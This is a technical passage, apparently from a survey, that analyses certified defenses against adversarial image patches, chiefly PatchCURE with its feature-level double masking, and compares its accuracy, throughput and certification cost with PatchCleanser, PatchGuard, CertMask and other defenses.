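Local attention compares fewer pairs of tokens. In the nine-token example, three groups of three need 9 comparisons instead of 36. This barely reduces the total computation, since comparing and mixing tokens accounts for only about 4% of the work in ViT-B/16. Small groups can even increase the total, because each group seems to have its own class token. The reported operation counts fit this design, and a single shared class token would carry information between groups. With 2 by 2 groups, the network would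 then process 245 tokens (49 groups of five) instead of the usual 197. It needs 21.1 billion operations per pass, 20% more than the 17.6 billion of plain ViT-B. With 14 by 2 groups, there are only seven groups and the count stays at 17.6 billion.

The main disadvantage of local attention is lower accuracy. Plain ViT-B classifies 83.7% of ImageNet images correctly. With local attention in all 12 layers and no defense, accuracy is 79.4% for 14 by 2 groups, 77.4% for 14 by 1 and 72.7% for 2 by 2. These networks combine information from different groups only at the end, by averaging.

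The same construction works for convolutional networks, with BagNet as the early part of a ResNet-50. Xiang and colleagues test receptive fields of 17, 33 and 45 pixels, which give undefended accuracies of 67.3%, 73.0% and 74.7%, compared with 80.1% for ResNet-50. BagNet-33 and the transformer with 2 by 2 groups have receptive fields of nearly the same small size and are almost equally accurate. The long bands give higher accuracy, probably because each covers much more of the image. BagNets are about 1.5 times slower than ResNet-50, while the transformer with 14 by 2 groups runs as fast as plain ViT-B.

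### From a pixel patch to corrupted features

The defender next works out how many groups a patch can corrupt. PatchGuard's bound is ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉, where p is the width of the patch, r is the width of the area each group covers, and s is the distance between neighbouring groups. Here r and s are equal. With 14 by 2 groups, both are 32 pixels, so a 32-pixel patch can corrupt at most ⌈(32 + 32 − 1) / 32⌉ = 2 of the seven bands.

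The defense then builds a covering mask set on the grid of groups. By default, each mask is as wide as the corrupted region and moves one group at a time. If a patch can reach w groups in a row of g, g − w + 1 masks are enough.

| Tokens per group | Groups | Groups a 32-pixel patch can reach | Masks | Share of features under one mask | Largest share under two masks | Masked predictions to certify |
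|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 49 | 4 | 36 | 8% | 16% | 666 |
| 14 by 1 | 14 | 3 | 12 | 21% | 43% | 78 |
| 14 by 2 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 29% | 57% | 21 |

The long bands need few masks because the masks move in only one direction, but each mask hides much more. As with pixel masks, widening the masks and moving them in larger steps reduces the number further. For 14 by 1 groups, steps of two columns would need 6 masks instead of 12. Xiang and colleagues tried larger steps with this shape, splitting the network at k = 3, and found that they increased speed but lowered clean and certified accuracy.

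A patch corrupts a whole group even if it covers only one of the group's pixels. With groups 32 pixels wide, patches from 2 to 33 pixels wide all require the same masks, so a smaller patch in that range is no easier to certify. With groups 16 pixels wide, a smaller patch can require smaller masks. Zhou and colleagues retrained PatchCURE with 14 by 1 groups, which are columns 16 pixels wide, and k = 6. They certified 53.4% of ImageNet images against a 32-pixel patch, which can reach three columns, and 63.5% against a 16-pixel patch, which can reach only two.

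The shape of the patch matters too. Because the masks are made of full-height bands, certificates for the square patch also cover a strip as tall as the image and up to 33 pixels wide, which occupies up to 15% of the image. But a patch 224 pixels wide and 5 pixels high touches every band, so only a mask over the entire feature map could hide it.

### Why the certificate carries over

To classify an image, PatchCURE computes the features once with the early layers, then runs double masking on them with the later layers, G, as the classifier. It first makes six predictions, each with a 14-by-2 mask applied to the features. If all six agree, PatchCURE returns their label after running the early layers once and the later layers six times. If they disagree, it adds second masks to the same stored features.

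For the proof, let x be a clean image with label y and x′ any attacked version of it. Their features are f = E(x) and f′ = E(x′). The two feature maps differ only in the groups that the patch reaches, and at least one mask m\* hides all of those groups. Therefore

f′ ⊙ m\* = f ⊙ m\*.

To certify the image, the defender checks that

G(f ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = y for every m₀ and every m₁ in the mask set.

This is two-mask correctness applied to features instead of pixels. The earlier proof doesn't require its input to be an image, so it still holds when f replaces x and G replaces F.

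Xiang and colleagues split the argument into two propositions. The first is that every attack on the pixels corrupts the feature map only within the region the bound allows. The second is that the double-masking certificate holds for every feature map corrupted only within that region. Together they imply that the defended network returns y for every attacked image.

The first proposition requires complete separation between groups. If E let any information pass from one group to another, f′ and f could differ outside the mask, and the equality would fail. The proof also assumes a stronger attacker than the real one, who can put any numbers into the corrupted groups. A real patch can produce only the features that E computes from some arrangement of pixels, so the defense may fail to certify an image whose prediction no patch could change.

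Other masking procedures can also be applied to features. Xiang and colleagues ran Minority Reports on the features to detect attacks. With 14 by 2 groups in all 12 layers, they certified detection for 64.7% of ImageNet images at 197 images per second. With an ordinary vision transformer and masks on the image, they certified detection for 74.3% at 2.5 images per second.

### Training with random feature masks

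Without the double-masking step, a PatchCURE model is an ordinary network that researchers can train with standard methods. Xiang and colleagues start their transformers from the weights of a masked autoencoder, as ViP does, and fine-tune them to classify ImageNet images. They train the BagNet versions from scratch.

During training, PatchCURE places random masks on the features after layer k, where the defense applies its masks at inference, so the later layers learn to classify from incomplete feature maps. This is the counterpart of PatchCleanser's Cutout training. Zhou and colleagues, who used the released training scripts, report that the scripts train on samples with one or two masks, the same numbers that double masking uses.

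With 14 by 2 groups in every layer, the defense lowers clean accuracy only from 79.4% to 78.3%. Most of the gap to plain ViT-B's 83.7% comes from local attention.

### How much computation the shared layers save

The 12 attention layers of ViT-B all have the same size, so each accounts for about a twelfth of a forward pass. The k early layers run once. If the defense calls the later part N times, the cost in full passes is about

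k/L + N(1 − k/L).

The operation counts reported for the model with 14 by 2 groups can test this formula. Dividing each count by the 17.6 billion operations of plain ViT-B gives the equivalent number of full passes, and solving for N then gives the average number of calls. The measured speeds give a second estimate.

| Splitting layer k | Operations per image | Cost in full passes | N from operation counts | N from measured speed |
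|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 27.4 billion | 1.6 | 7.7 | 10.1 |
| 10 | 38.6 billion | 2.2 | 8.2 | 9.9 |
| 9 | 48.8 billion | 2.8 | 8.1 | 10.1 |
| 6 | 76.3 billion | 4.3 | 7.7 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 101.8 billion | 5.8 | 7.4 | 10.4 |
| 0 | 92.0 billion | 5.2 | 5.2 | 9.7 |

From k = 3 to k = 11, the operation counts imply 7.4 to 8.2 calls. This is plausible, since the first round takes six calls and some images need a second round. The number hardly depends on k, as the formula assumes. The measured speeds imply about ten calls at every k. They also reflect work that operation counts leave out, such as moving features in memory, which may explain the difference.

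The operation count at k = 0 is lower than the count at k = 3 and equals only 5.2 full passes, although the first round alone should take six. Xiang and colleagues do not explain this, but the program may skip hidden tokens when it masks the input. A pass without the 56 tokens under one mask takes about 12.4 billion operations, and 7.4 such passes would add up to 92 billion. However, the measured speed at k = 0 shows little sign of such a saving.

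According to the formula, moving a layer from the early part to the later part adds (N − 1)/L of a pass. With eight calls, this is 0.58 passes, or about 10 billion operations. Repeating one layer increases the computation needed to classify an image by more than half, from 17.6 to 27.4 billion operations. Sharing the first six layers saves less than half of the computation, because the other six still run about eight times. To be nearly as fast as an undefended network, a defense has to share nearly all the layers.

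Group shape affects the amount of computation as much as depth does. With 2 by 2 groups, the first round takes 36 calls, so each repeated layer adds at least 35/12, or 2.9, passes. Splitting at k = 11 would then take at least 3.9 full passes, compared with 1.6 for 14 by 2 groups.

Certification benefits from the shared layers too. It still covers every pair of masks, so its cost is

k/L + (1 − k/L) × n(n + 1)/2.

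For 14 by 2 groups and k = 6, this is 0.5 + 0.5 × 21 = 11 full passes, compared with 666 for PatchCleanser. Most of that reduction comes from using 6 masks instead of 36, and sharing the early layers roughly halves what is left. In their code's documentation, Xiang and colleagues estimate that one of the commands for their main ImageNet results takes three days on one graphics card and the others take 24 hours in total. The slow command probably runs a version with 36 masks at the input. At ViT-B's measured speed, 666 full passes for each of the 50,000 images would take about two days.

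### The two ends of the range

At k = 0 there is no early part, and the masks hide the input squares before the first attention layer. With masks built from 2 by 2 groups, PatchCURE is then essentially PatchCleanser. Both use 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels, but PatchCURE's line up with the transformer's input squares. Clean accuracy is 82.5% for both, and certified accuracy is 61.6% for PatchCURE and 61.1% for PatchCleanser. Both networks were trained only on ImageNet, so these figures are slightly lower than those in the original PatchCleanser paper.

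At k = L, all the attention layers run once. For each mask, the defense repeats only the final step, which averages the visible features and applies a linear classifier. This step takes less than a million operations, or about one twenty-thousandth of a forward pass. Thirty-six repetitions add about 0.2% to the computation of a forward pass, and the 666 needed for a certificate add less than 4%. The number of masked predictions still grows quadratically, but each takes so little computation that the growth hardly matters. With 14 by 2 groups, the defended network classifies 189.9 images per second, compared with 191.7 for plain ViT-B on the same graphics card.

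The best group shape depends on where the network splits. At k = 0, the three versions have the same architecture and differ mainly in their masks, and the smallest masks give the highest certified accuracy, with 61.6% for 2 by 2 groups, compared with 53.8% for 14 by 1 and 47.8% for 14 by 2. At k = 12, the figures are 46.8%, 47.1% and 44.2%. Small groups still allow small masks, but the network can relate fragments only by averaging them, which cancels most of the advantage.

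Between these extremes, a few layers of global attention in the later part recover much of the lost accuracy. The model that Zhou and colleagues retrained, with 14 by 1 groups in the first six layers, reached 81.4% clean and 53.4% certified accuracy, within about one point of the k = 0 version in clean accuracy and half a point in certified accuracy. By the compute formula, it needs at least 6.5 full passes per image instead of 12.

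### Double masking and PatchGuard on the same networks

At k = L, PatchCURE has the same structure as PatchGuard, an earlier defense by Xiang and colleagues. Both run a network with small receptive fields once and then combine its features to limit the damage from a patch, though each combines them differently. Xiang and colleagues tested both methods with the same backbones (the network architectures before the final step). The table gives results for a 32-pixel patch on ImageNet.

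| Backbone | Clean accuracy, PatchGuard | Clean accuracy, PatchCURE | Certified accuracy, PatchGuard | Certified accuracy, PatchCURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, 14 by 2 groups | 76.9% | 78.3% | 23.1% | 44.2% |
| ViT, 14 by 1 groups | 75.2% | 76.3% | 29.9% | 47.1% |
| ViT, 2 by 2 groups | 69.6% | 71.3% | 33.0% | 46.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 60.4% | 65.4% | 27.6% | 44.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 67.2% | 70.8% | 24.0% | 42.2% |
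| BagNet-45 | 67.9% | 72.4% | 16.0% | 34.9% |

One of the paper's tables swaps PatchCURE's certified accuracies for BagNet-17 and BagNet-33. With either assignment, double masking adds at least 13.8 points of certified accuracy on every backbone and also raises clean accuracy.

The better backbone contributes much less to certified accuracy than double masking does. Replacing the original PatchGuard's BagNet-17 with the 14 by 2 transformer raises clean accuracy by 22 points but lowers certified accuracy from 26.0% to 23.1%. All of this version's improvement in certified accuracy over the original PatchGuard therefore comes from double masking.

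A comparison of the two certificates suggests why. Let T_c(A) be the total evidence for class c outside a window A, and T_c(A, B) the total outside both A and B. For the correct class y and every wrong class z, PatchGuard's certificate requires

T_y(A, B) > T_z(A) for all windows A and B.

The correct class loses two windows of evidence and the wrong class only one. Double masking hides the same two windows from every class, so for the same scores its certificate requires only

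T_y(A, B) > T_z(A, B) for all windows A and B.

PatchGuard sets negative scores to zero, so T_z(A) is never smaller than T_z(A, B). If both methods used these scores, double masking would certify every image that PatchGuard certifies, and possibly more. PatchCURE does not set negative scores to zero, so this does not prove the same for the two defenses as tested, but it is consistent with their results. A larger second window removes more evidence from the correct class alone, and the gain from double masking grows from 13.8 points when a window covers 8% of the features to 17.2 points at 21% and 21.1 points at 29%.

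On transformers, double masking reduces speed by at most 4% compared with PatchGuard. On BagNets the reduction is 25% to 36%, probably because their finer feature grids need many more masks. With BagNet-17, moving the mask one feature at a time gives 441 masks, compared with 36 or fewer for the transformers.

### Limits of the design

Like double masking, PatchCURE requires the defender to estimate the size and shape of the patch in advance. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this requirement and suggest relaxing it as one direction for future work.

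They also tested patches up to 192 pixels wide and found the version with 14 by 2 groups and k = 12 the most sensitive to larger patches. In that version, a patch more than 65 pixels wide can reach four of the seven bands, and two masks of four bands each can hide the entire feature map. The network then has nothing to classify and can only guess the same class for every image, so it can be right under every pair of masks only for images of that class. With 14 by 1 groups, two masks can hide the whole map once the patch is more than 81 pixels wide. With 2 by 2 groups, two masks leave part of the map visible for patches up to 161 pixels wide. PatchCleanser, which masks the pixels directly, was the most robust to large patches in their tests.

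PatchCURE's other limitation is that it needs its own network. Xiang and colleagues designed PatchCleanser to work with any image classifier, but for any k above 0, PatchCURE changes how the early layers work, so the defender has to retrain the network. Using a different splitting layer or group shape changes the architecture again and requires more retraining. The defender therefore has to choose a balance between speed and accuracy before training, or keep several trained networks to choose from.

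Each new type of classifier also needs its own version with small receptive fields, and Xiang and colleagues provide such versions only for ViT and ResNet. Zhou and colleagues built their 2026 defense on the PatchCURE code. They describe that code as tightly coupled to its customized ViT and BagNet, and they leave support for other networks to future work.

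## The trade-off between throughput, clean accuracy and certified accuracy

To choose a PatchCURE setting before training, a defender needs to know how each one affects speed and accuracy. Published speeds are hard to compare because research groups time their defenses with different hardware and code. Xiang and colleagues therefore timed PatchCURE and the main earlier defenses on the same graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A4000, in batches of four images.

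The table gives each defense's ImageNet results for a square patch covering 2% of the image. In the PatchCURE rows, the first k of the 12 layers run once per image and the rest run once per mask. "Fast" and "accurate" mark two versions of the same defense.

| Defense | Images per second | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ViT-B) | 191.7 | 83.7% | – |
| PatchCURE, 14 by 2, k = 12 | 189.9 | 78.3% | 44.2% |
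| PatchCURE, 14 by 1, k = 12 | 182.0 | 76.3% | 47.1% |
| BagCert | 181.4 | 45.3% | 22.7% |
| PatchGuard | 177.4 | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCURE, 2 by 2, k = 12 | 158.1 | 71.3% | 46.8% |
| PatchCURE, 14 by 2, k = 11 | 109.0 | 79.1% | 45.9% |
| PatchCURE, 14 by 2, k = 9 | 58.4 | 80.0% | 46.7% |
| PatchCURE, 14 by 2, k = 6 | 34.4 | 81.8% | 47.5% |
| Smoothed ViT (fast) | 20.5 | 67.3% | 33.0% |
| PatchCURE, 14 by 2, k = 0 | 19.7 | 82.2% | 47.8% |
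| PatchCleanser (fast) | 12.5 | 82.0% | 55.1% |
| PatchCURE, 14 by 1, k = 0 | 8.3 | 82.5% | 53.8% |
| ECViT | 2.25 | 78.6% | 41.7% |
| PatchCleanser (accurate) | 2.1 | 82.5% | 61.1% |
| PatchCURE, 2 by 2, k = 0 | 2.0 | 82.5% | 61.6% |
| De-Randomized Smoothing | 1.5 | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| ViP (accurate) | 0.8 | 75.8% | 40.4% |
| Smoothed ViT (accurate) | 0.8 | 73.2% | 38.2% |

### Which defenses dominate others

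One defense dominates another if it is at least as good in all three columns and better in at least one. A defender who cares only about these three measures has no reason to choose a dominated defense.

PatchCURE with 14 by 2 groups and k = 12 dominates PatchGuard, BagCert, De-Randomized Smoothing, ViP and both versions of Smoothed ViT. It does not dominate ECViT, whose clean accuracy is 0.3 points higher, but the k = 11 version does and is 48 times as fast as ECViT. PatchCleanser is the only earlier defense in the table that no PatchCURE setting dominates.

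Some PatchCURE settings also dominate others. At k = 12, 14 by 1 groups beat 2 by 2 groups in every column. The 14 by 2 version beats all three versions built on BagNet, the fastest of which classifies 136.8 images per second.

Dominance does not depend on the size of a difference. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, PatchGuard's method ran 2% faster than PatchCURE on the 14 by 2 transformer, so PatchCURE does not strictly dominate that version of PatchGuard, even though PatchCURE certifies nearly twice as many images.

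### What the extra computation buys

Repeating more layers raises clean and certified accuracy by similar amounts. With 14 by 2 groups, moving the split from k = 12 to k = 0 adds 3.9 points of clean accuracy and 3.6 points of certified accuracy but cuts throughput from 189.9 to 19.7 images per second. The clean and certified gains are 6.2 and 6.7 points for 14 by 1 groups, and 11.2 and 14.8 points for 2 by 2 groups. Small groups probably gain more because local attention lowers their accuracy more.

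Most of the accuracy gain comes from repeating the last six layers. The 14 by 2 model takes 5.3 milliseconds per image at k = 12, and each repeated layer adds about 4 milliseconds. Lowering k from 12 to 6 adds 24 milliseconds and raises clean accuracy by 3.5 points and certified accuracy by 3.3. Lowering it to 0 adds another 22 milliseconds but raises them by only 0.4 and 0.3 points. Since each setting is a separately trained network, differences this small could come from variation between training runs.

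Smaller masks mainly raise certified accuracy, but only if enough layers run after the masking. At k = 0, changing from 14 by 2 to 2 by 2 groups raises certified accuracy by 13.8 points and clean accuracy by only 0.3, but makes the defense about ten times slower. At k = 12, the same change raises certified accuracy by less than 3 points and lowers clean accuracy by 7 points.

The settings between k = 12 and k = 0 for 14 by 2 groups are therefore useful mainly for their clean accuracy. With 14 by 1 groups and k = 12, PatchCURE certifies 47.1% of images at 182 images per second. The 14 by 2 versions with k = 11 and k = 9 certify fewer images and run more slowly. With k = 0, the 14 by 2 version certifies only 0.7 points more than the 14 by 1 version, at about a ninth of the speed. A defender who wants a large increase in certified accuracy needs smaller masks as well as more repeated layers.

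### Is PatchCURE the best at every speed?

Xiang and colleagues describe PatchCURE in their conference slides as the best defense across all efficiency levels. If PatchCleanser counts as a separate defense, its fast version is a counterexample. The fast version classifies 12.5 images per second and certifies 55.1% of images, while PatchCURE with 14 by 1 groups and k = 0 classifies 8.3 images per second and certifies 53.8%. This PatchCURE configuration is better only in clean accuracy, by 0.5 points.

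The masks probably explain this result. Fast PatchCleanser needs about as many operations as 12 full passes, which suggests that it uses nine masks. Any two of these masks together hide at most 37% of the image, while two of the 12 bands in PatchCURE's 14 by 1 version hide up to 43%. Fast PatchCleanser therefore makes fewer predictions and leaves more of the image visible.

The slides count PatchCleanser as PatchCURE with masks at the input layer, and they describe the framework as including every existing defense that scales to full-size ImageNet. The claim is then true by definition, because any earlier defense that performed better would itself count as PatchCURE. The claim does not hold for the settings that Xiang and colleagues list under the name PatchCURE.

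PatchCURE could also use nine square masks. Grouping the features 2 by 2 gives a 7 by 7 grid of groups, and a 32-pixel patch can corrupt a 2 by 2 block of them. Nine masks of 3 by 3 groups, moved two groups at a time, cover every such block, and each is as large as one of PatchCleanser's masks. At k = 6, the first round would take about half the computation of PatchCleanser's nine full passes. The main results don't include this setting, so its accuracy is unknown.

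### Choosing a setting for 30 images per second

If a camera delivers 30 images per second and the defender has one A4000 GPU, the defender should choose the smallest k that keeps up with the camera. Xiang and colleagues advise setting k to the largest value that meets the speed requirement, but this must be a mistake, because a larger k is always faster.

For 14 by 2 groups, k = 6 is the smallest listed value that meets the limit, with 34.4 images per second, 81.8% clean accuracy and 47.5% certified accuracy. If clean accuracy matters less, 14 by 1 groups with k = 12 certify almost as many images and leave most of the card's time free. A 14 by 1 version with k = 10 might be a better compromise. Interpolating between the measured speeds puts it at about 40 images per second, and its certified accuracy is probably between 47.1% and 53.8%.

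These speeds are averages over clean images, and attacked images can take longer. In the 14 by 2 model, a 32-pixel patch usually touches two of the seven bands, and only one of the six masks hides both. If the patch fools the network under the other five masks, the defense needs a second round, for a total of 12 calls to the later layers. The operation counts imply about eight calls on clean images.

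| Splitting layer | Measured time for one clean image | Estimated time with 12 calls |
|---|---|---|
| k = 6 | 32.4 ms | about 49 ms |
| k = 9 | 21.1 ms | about 29 ms |
| k = 12 | 10.3 ms | about 10 ms |

A system that processes 30 images per second has 33 milliseconds for each one. If it has to finish every image on time during an ordinary attack, k = 6 is too slow and k = 9 is just fast enough. Moving from k = 6 to k = 9 lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points and certified accuracy by 0.8 points. An attacker who makes several masks disagree could slow k = 9 further. The same attack would add little delay at k = 12, because each extra prediction repeats only a tiny final step.

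### Other datasets

Xiang and colleagues repeated part of the comparison on CIFAR-10, enlarging the images to 224 by 224 pixels and again using a 2% patch.

| Defense | Images per second | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ViT-B) | 188.3 | 98.1% | – |
| PatchCURE, 14 by 2, k = 12 | 190.0 | 95.3% | 67.6% |
| PatchCURE, 14 by 2, k = 6 | 44.4 | 96.8% | 70.3% |
| PatchCURE, 2 by 2, k = 3 | 5.0 | 97.8% | 80.5% |
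| PatchCleanser | 3.8 | 98.0% | 86.5% |
| ECViT | 2.3 | 93.5% | 76.4% |
| Smoothed ViT | 0.7 | 90.8% | 67.6% |

The fastest PatchCURE version has less of an advantage here than on ImageNet. ECViT's certified accuracy is 8.8 points higher, although ECViT is over 80 times slower. The 2 by 2 version with k = 3 dominates ECViT, but it is a poor alternative to PatchCleanser because it is only 1.3 times as fast and its certified accuracy is 6 points lower.

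A later result suggests a better compromise. Zhou and colleagues retrained PatchCURE with 14 by 1 groups and k = 6, and reached 98.2% clean and 80.9% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a patch of the same size. They did not report its throughput, but interpolating between the ImageNet speeds for k = 12 and k = 0 gives about 16 images per second on an A4000, roughly three times the speed of the 2 by 2 version with k = 3.

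On ImageNet, the same retrained model is slightly less accurate than nine-mask PatchCleanser and would probably be slightly faster. Zhou and colleagues also confirmed masking's advantage over voting, since a defense that votes on 19-pixel strips reached only 71.4% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy in their tests.

High clean accuracy does not ensure high certified accuracy. With 14 by 2 groups and k = 6, Xiang and colleagues measured 95.7% clean accuracy but only 33.8% certified accuracy on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. A pair of masks can hide 57% of the image, which may leave too little of a digit to identify it. On CIFAR-100, the same setting gave 85.2% clean accuracy and 40.2% certified accuracy.

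Training can change the results as much as the choice of defense. In tests by Saxena and colleagues on patched traffic signs, PatchCleanser lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 without mask-aware training from 76.6% to 74.6%.

### Larger networks and larger patches

A defender with computing power to spare can use a larger network instead of repeating layers. ViT-L has 24 attention layers and is about three times as slow as ViT-B. With 14 by 2 groups and all 24 layers shared, it classified 58.0 images per second and reached 80.3% clean and 47.7% certified accuracy. ViT-B with k = 9 has almost the same speed, 58.4 images per second, and reached 80.0% and 46.7%. (The paper's separate comparison of model sizes gives 46.2% for the same ViT-B setting.)

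Xiang and colleagues present this as an advantage for ViT-B, which matches ViT-L with 516 megabytes of memory instead of 1,203. But ViT-L is slightly more accurate, and second rounds would hardly slow it down because it shares all its attention layers. It may therefore be the better choice when memory is plentiful and each image must be processed within a fixed time.

The ranking also depends on patch size, so the PatchCURE settings that do best against a 2% patch may not do best against a larger one. The 14 by 1 version with k = 12 dominates the 2 by 2 version in the main table, but the 2 by 2 version may be better against large patches because its masks leave part of the image visible up to a larger patch size. When Xiang and colleagues tested larger patches, the fast PatchCURE versions certified more images than Smoothed ViT at almost every size.

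### Detection instead of recovery

PatchCURE can also detect attacks by running Minority Reports on its features and raising an alarm whenever the masked predictions disagree. The table gives results on ImageNet for a 2% patch.

| Detection defense | Images per second | Clean and certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE, 14 by 2, k = 12 | 196.8 | 64.7% |
| PatchCURE, 14 by 1, k = 12 | 192.3 | 63.5% |
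| PatchCURE, 2 by 2, k = 12 | 166.5 | 59.5% |
| Minority Reports with ViT-B | 2.5 | 74.3% |
| ViP | 2.5 | 74.6% |

On the 14 by 2 network, switching from recovery to detection raises certified accuracy from 44.2% to 64.7% but lowers clean accuracy from 78.3% to 64.7%. The two accuracies are equal with detection because Xiang and colleagues count an alarm on a clean image as an error. A clean image therefore counts as correct only if every masked prediction is correct, which is also the condition for certification.

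The 14 by 2 groups certify the most images for detection, although they certify the fewest for recovery at k = 12. Detection requires correct predictions under only one mask at a time, so the large bands do less harm and the network's higher accuracy matters more.

*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) describes HiCert, a detection defense that can certify more images without additional forward passes. Minority Reports can certify an image only if every masked prediction is correct, but HiCert also allows wrong predictions if the network's confidence in each of them is below a fixed threshold.

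Suppose a patch changes the final label to a wrong one. The mask that hides the patch gives the same prediction as it would on the clean image. If that prediction differs from the final label, HiCert raises an alarm because the labels disagree. If it matches, it must be one of the wrong predictions, so its confidence is below the threshold, which also triggers an alarm. The disadvantage is that clean images with a low-confidence masked prediction trigger alarms too.

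Experiments in the same paper suggest that Minority Reports' stricter rule underestimates robustness very little on ImageNet, where attacks with a 32-pixel patch got past the basic detector on almost all the images it could not certify. On traffic signs, attacks succeeded on more than a quarter of the uncertified images.

### How reliable are the measurements?

Xiang and colleagues had no public code or trained weights for ECViT, ViP and BagCert, so their comparison uses accuracies from the original papers and speeds measured on their own reimplementations. They report that different weights hardly affect speed, which is plausible because these defenses always process the same number of image parts.

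Training data and methods differ too. The PatchCleanser version in the table was trained without the original's extra pretraining images, which makes the comparison with PatchCURE fairer. PatchGuard's figures come from an older network, but even with a newly trained BagNet-17, PatchGuard is far less accurate than PatchCURE's fastest version.

The comparison may exaggerate how slow Smoothed ViT is. Its accurate version is 240 times slower than plain ViT-B here, but the original paper measured it as 62 times slower on an A100. Its operation count equals only about 52 full passes, so much of the difference probably comes from how the code runs. Even at the original ratio, Smoothed ViT would classify only about three images per second, and PatchCURE would still dominate it.

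PatchCleanser may be at a disadvantage too. With 36 masks, its operation count equals about 68 full passes per ImageNet image, while the timings in the original paper imply roughly 40. Xiang and colleagues' pseudocode for double masking tries all the second-round masks for each first-round mask that disagrees, while PatchCleanser's released code stops at the first mismatch. If this explains the gap, stopping early would raise PatchCleanser's speed from 2.1 to about 3.6 images per second. PatchCURE settings with repeated layers would also gain, but those with few masks would gain less.

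The CIFAR-10 speeds support this explanation. PatchCleanser classifies 3.8 CIFAR-10 images per second, although the undefended network is no faster on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. If each pass takes the same time on both datasets, a CIFAR-10 image needs about 38 passes, just over the 36 in the first round. The defense is faster when the masked predictions agree, so speeds measured on one dataset do not apply to another.

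Throughput, latency, operation counts and memory also rank the designs differently. Latency is the time to process one image on its own.

| Model or defense | Images per second | Latency | Operations per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 295.5 | 11.8 ms | 4.1 billion | 255 MB |
| ViT-B, undefended | 191.7 | 7.5 ms | 17.6 billion | 361 MB |
| PatchCURE, 14 by 2, k = 6 | 34.4 | 32.4 ms | 76.3 billion | 518 MB |
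| Smoothed ViT (fast) | 20.5 | 177.3 ms | 63.3 billion | 343 MB |
| PatchCleanser (accurate) | 2.1 | 460.6 ms | 1,205 billion | 2,303 MB |
| ECViT | 2.25 | 1,593.9 ms | 921 billion | 345 MB |

ResNet-50 classifies more images per second than ViT-B but takes longer to classify a single image. PatchCleanser and ECViT have nearly the same throughput, but PatchCleanser classifies a single image more than three times as fast and uses almost seven times as much memory. Xiang and colleagues explain that memory use depends heavily on whether the program processes masked images together or one by one.

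PatchCleanser's measured slowdown depends on batch size. ViT-B alone classifies 113.4 images per second one at a time and 199.9 in batches of 32, because larger batches use the graphics card more fully. PatchCleanser classifies 2.0 to 2.1 images per second at both batch sizes, probably because its masked copies already fill the card. It is therefore about 57 times slower than ViT-B alone on single images and 95 times slower in batches of 32.

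Small differences in speed are a poor basis for choosing between designs, because the reported figures vary from table to table. The paper lists PatchGuard's throughput as 177.4 images per second in one table and 162.9 in another, and its figures for BagCert also differ by about 10%. All the measurements come from a workstation graphics card, and Xiang and colleagues leave embedded devices to future work.

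More recent papers add accuracy figures but little information about speed. Zhou and colleagues report certification time in hours but not throughput, and Lyu and colleagues report no running times for their single-round defense. Both papers use ViT-B or networks of similar age, so they do not show how much the trade-off would improve with stronger networks.

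## How many masks at once a guarantee needs (2023–2026)

So far, every mask-based certificate of recovery has required the classifier to be right under pairs of masks. If it only had to be right under one mask at a time, a certificate with n masks would take n forward passes instead of n(n + 1)/2. In March 2026, Lyu and colleagues published CertMask at the AAAI conference, which they describe as a certified defense that needs only one round of masking. They report that it certifies 75.5% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. However, its single round uses more masks than PatchCleanser uses pairs of masks, and its voting rule can return the wrong label.

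### How CertMask places its masks

A mask M pixels wide hides a patch p pixels wide if the patch's centre lies within the mask's middle M − p pixels. Placing these middle zones side by side guarantees that at least one mask hides the patch. CertMask overlaps these zones so that k different masks (a new meaning of k) hide each patch position.

The main experiments use k = 6, with three overlapping masks across and two down. The masks are therefore (M − p)/3 pixels apart horizontally and (M − p)/2 pixels apart vertically. A mask that runs past one edge of the image continues at the opposite edge. For an image w pixels wide and high, the number of masks is

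n = ⌈3w / (M − p)⌉ × ⌈2w / (M − p)⌉.

CertMask classifies the image once under each mask and chooses a label as follows:

1. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree and one class has exactly k votes, it returns that class as the certified prediction.
3. Otherwise, it returns the class with the most votes.

Step 2 seems to rely on the k masks that hide the patch all voting for the true class. If the attacker wins all the remaining votes, the true class still has exactly k votes.

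### More masks than PatchCleanser has pairs

In CertMask, Lyu and colleagues use masks 48 pixels wide against a 32-pixel patch. By their formula, a 224-pixel image needs 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. PatchCleanser classifies an undisputed image with 36 forward passes and certifies it with 666. The number of passes PatchCleanser needs for certification grows quadratically with the number of masks, while CertMask's grows linearly, but CertMask uses about 33 times as many masks.

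The formula overestimates slightly because it also covers patches that extend past the edge of the image. But hiding every patch position with six masks still takes at least 774 masks, since each 48-pixel mask hides a 32-pixel patch at no more than 17 × 17 = 289 of the patch's 37,249 possible positions.

Lyu and colleagues did not time CertMask. Xiang and colleagues measured 16.7 milliseconds per pass for their vision transformer, and at that speed 1,176 passes would take almost 20 seconds. PatchCleanser took 0.67 seconds per image on the same GPU.

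The number of masks rises steeply when they are only slightly wider than the patch. For patches covering 1% of the image, about 23 pixels wide, Lyu and colleagues use 32-pixel masks, and the formula gives 3,750 of them. For the smallest patches in their CIFAR-10 tests, about 14 pixels wide after the images are enlarged, they use 16-pixel masks. The formula then gives 75,264 masks, which is more than the 50,176 places on the image where a mask can start.

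Larger masks reduce the number of forward passes CertMask needs, but also its reported accuracy. On ImageNet with k = 6, certified accuracy fell from 76% with 40-pixel masks to 62% with 120-pixel masks. The larger masks need only about 50 passes for a patch covering 2% or 3% of the image. So even if the reported certificates are valid, CertMask is no more accurate than PatchCleanser when its single round needs roughly as many passes as PatchCleanser's first.

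### An attacker who gives a vote away

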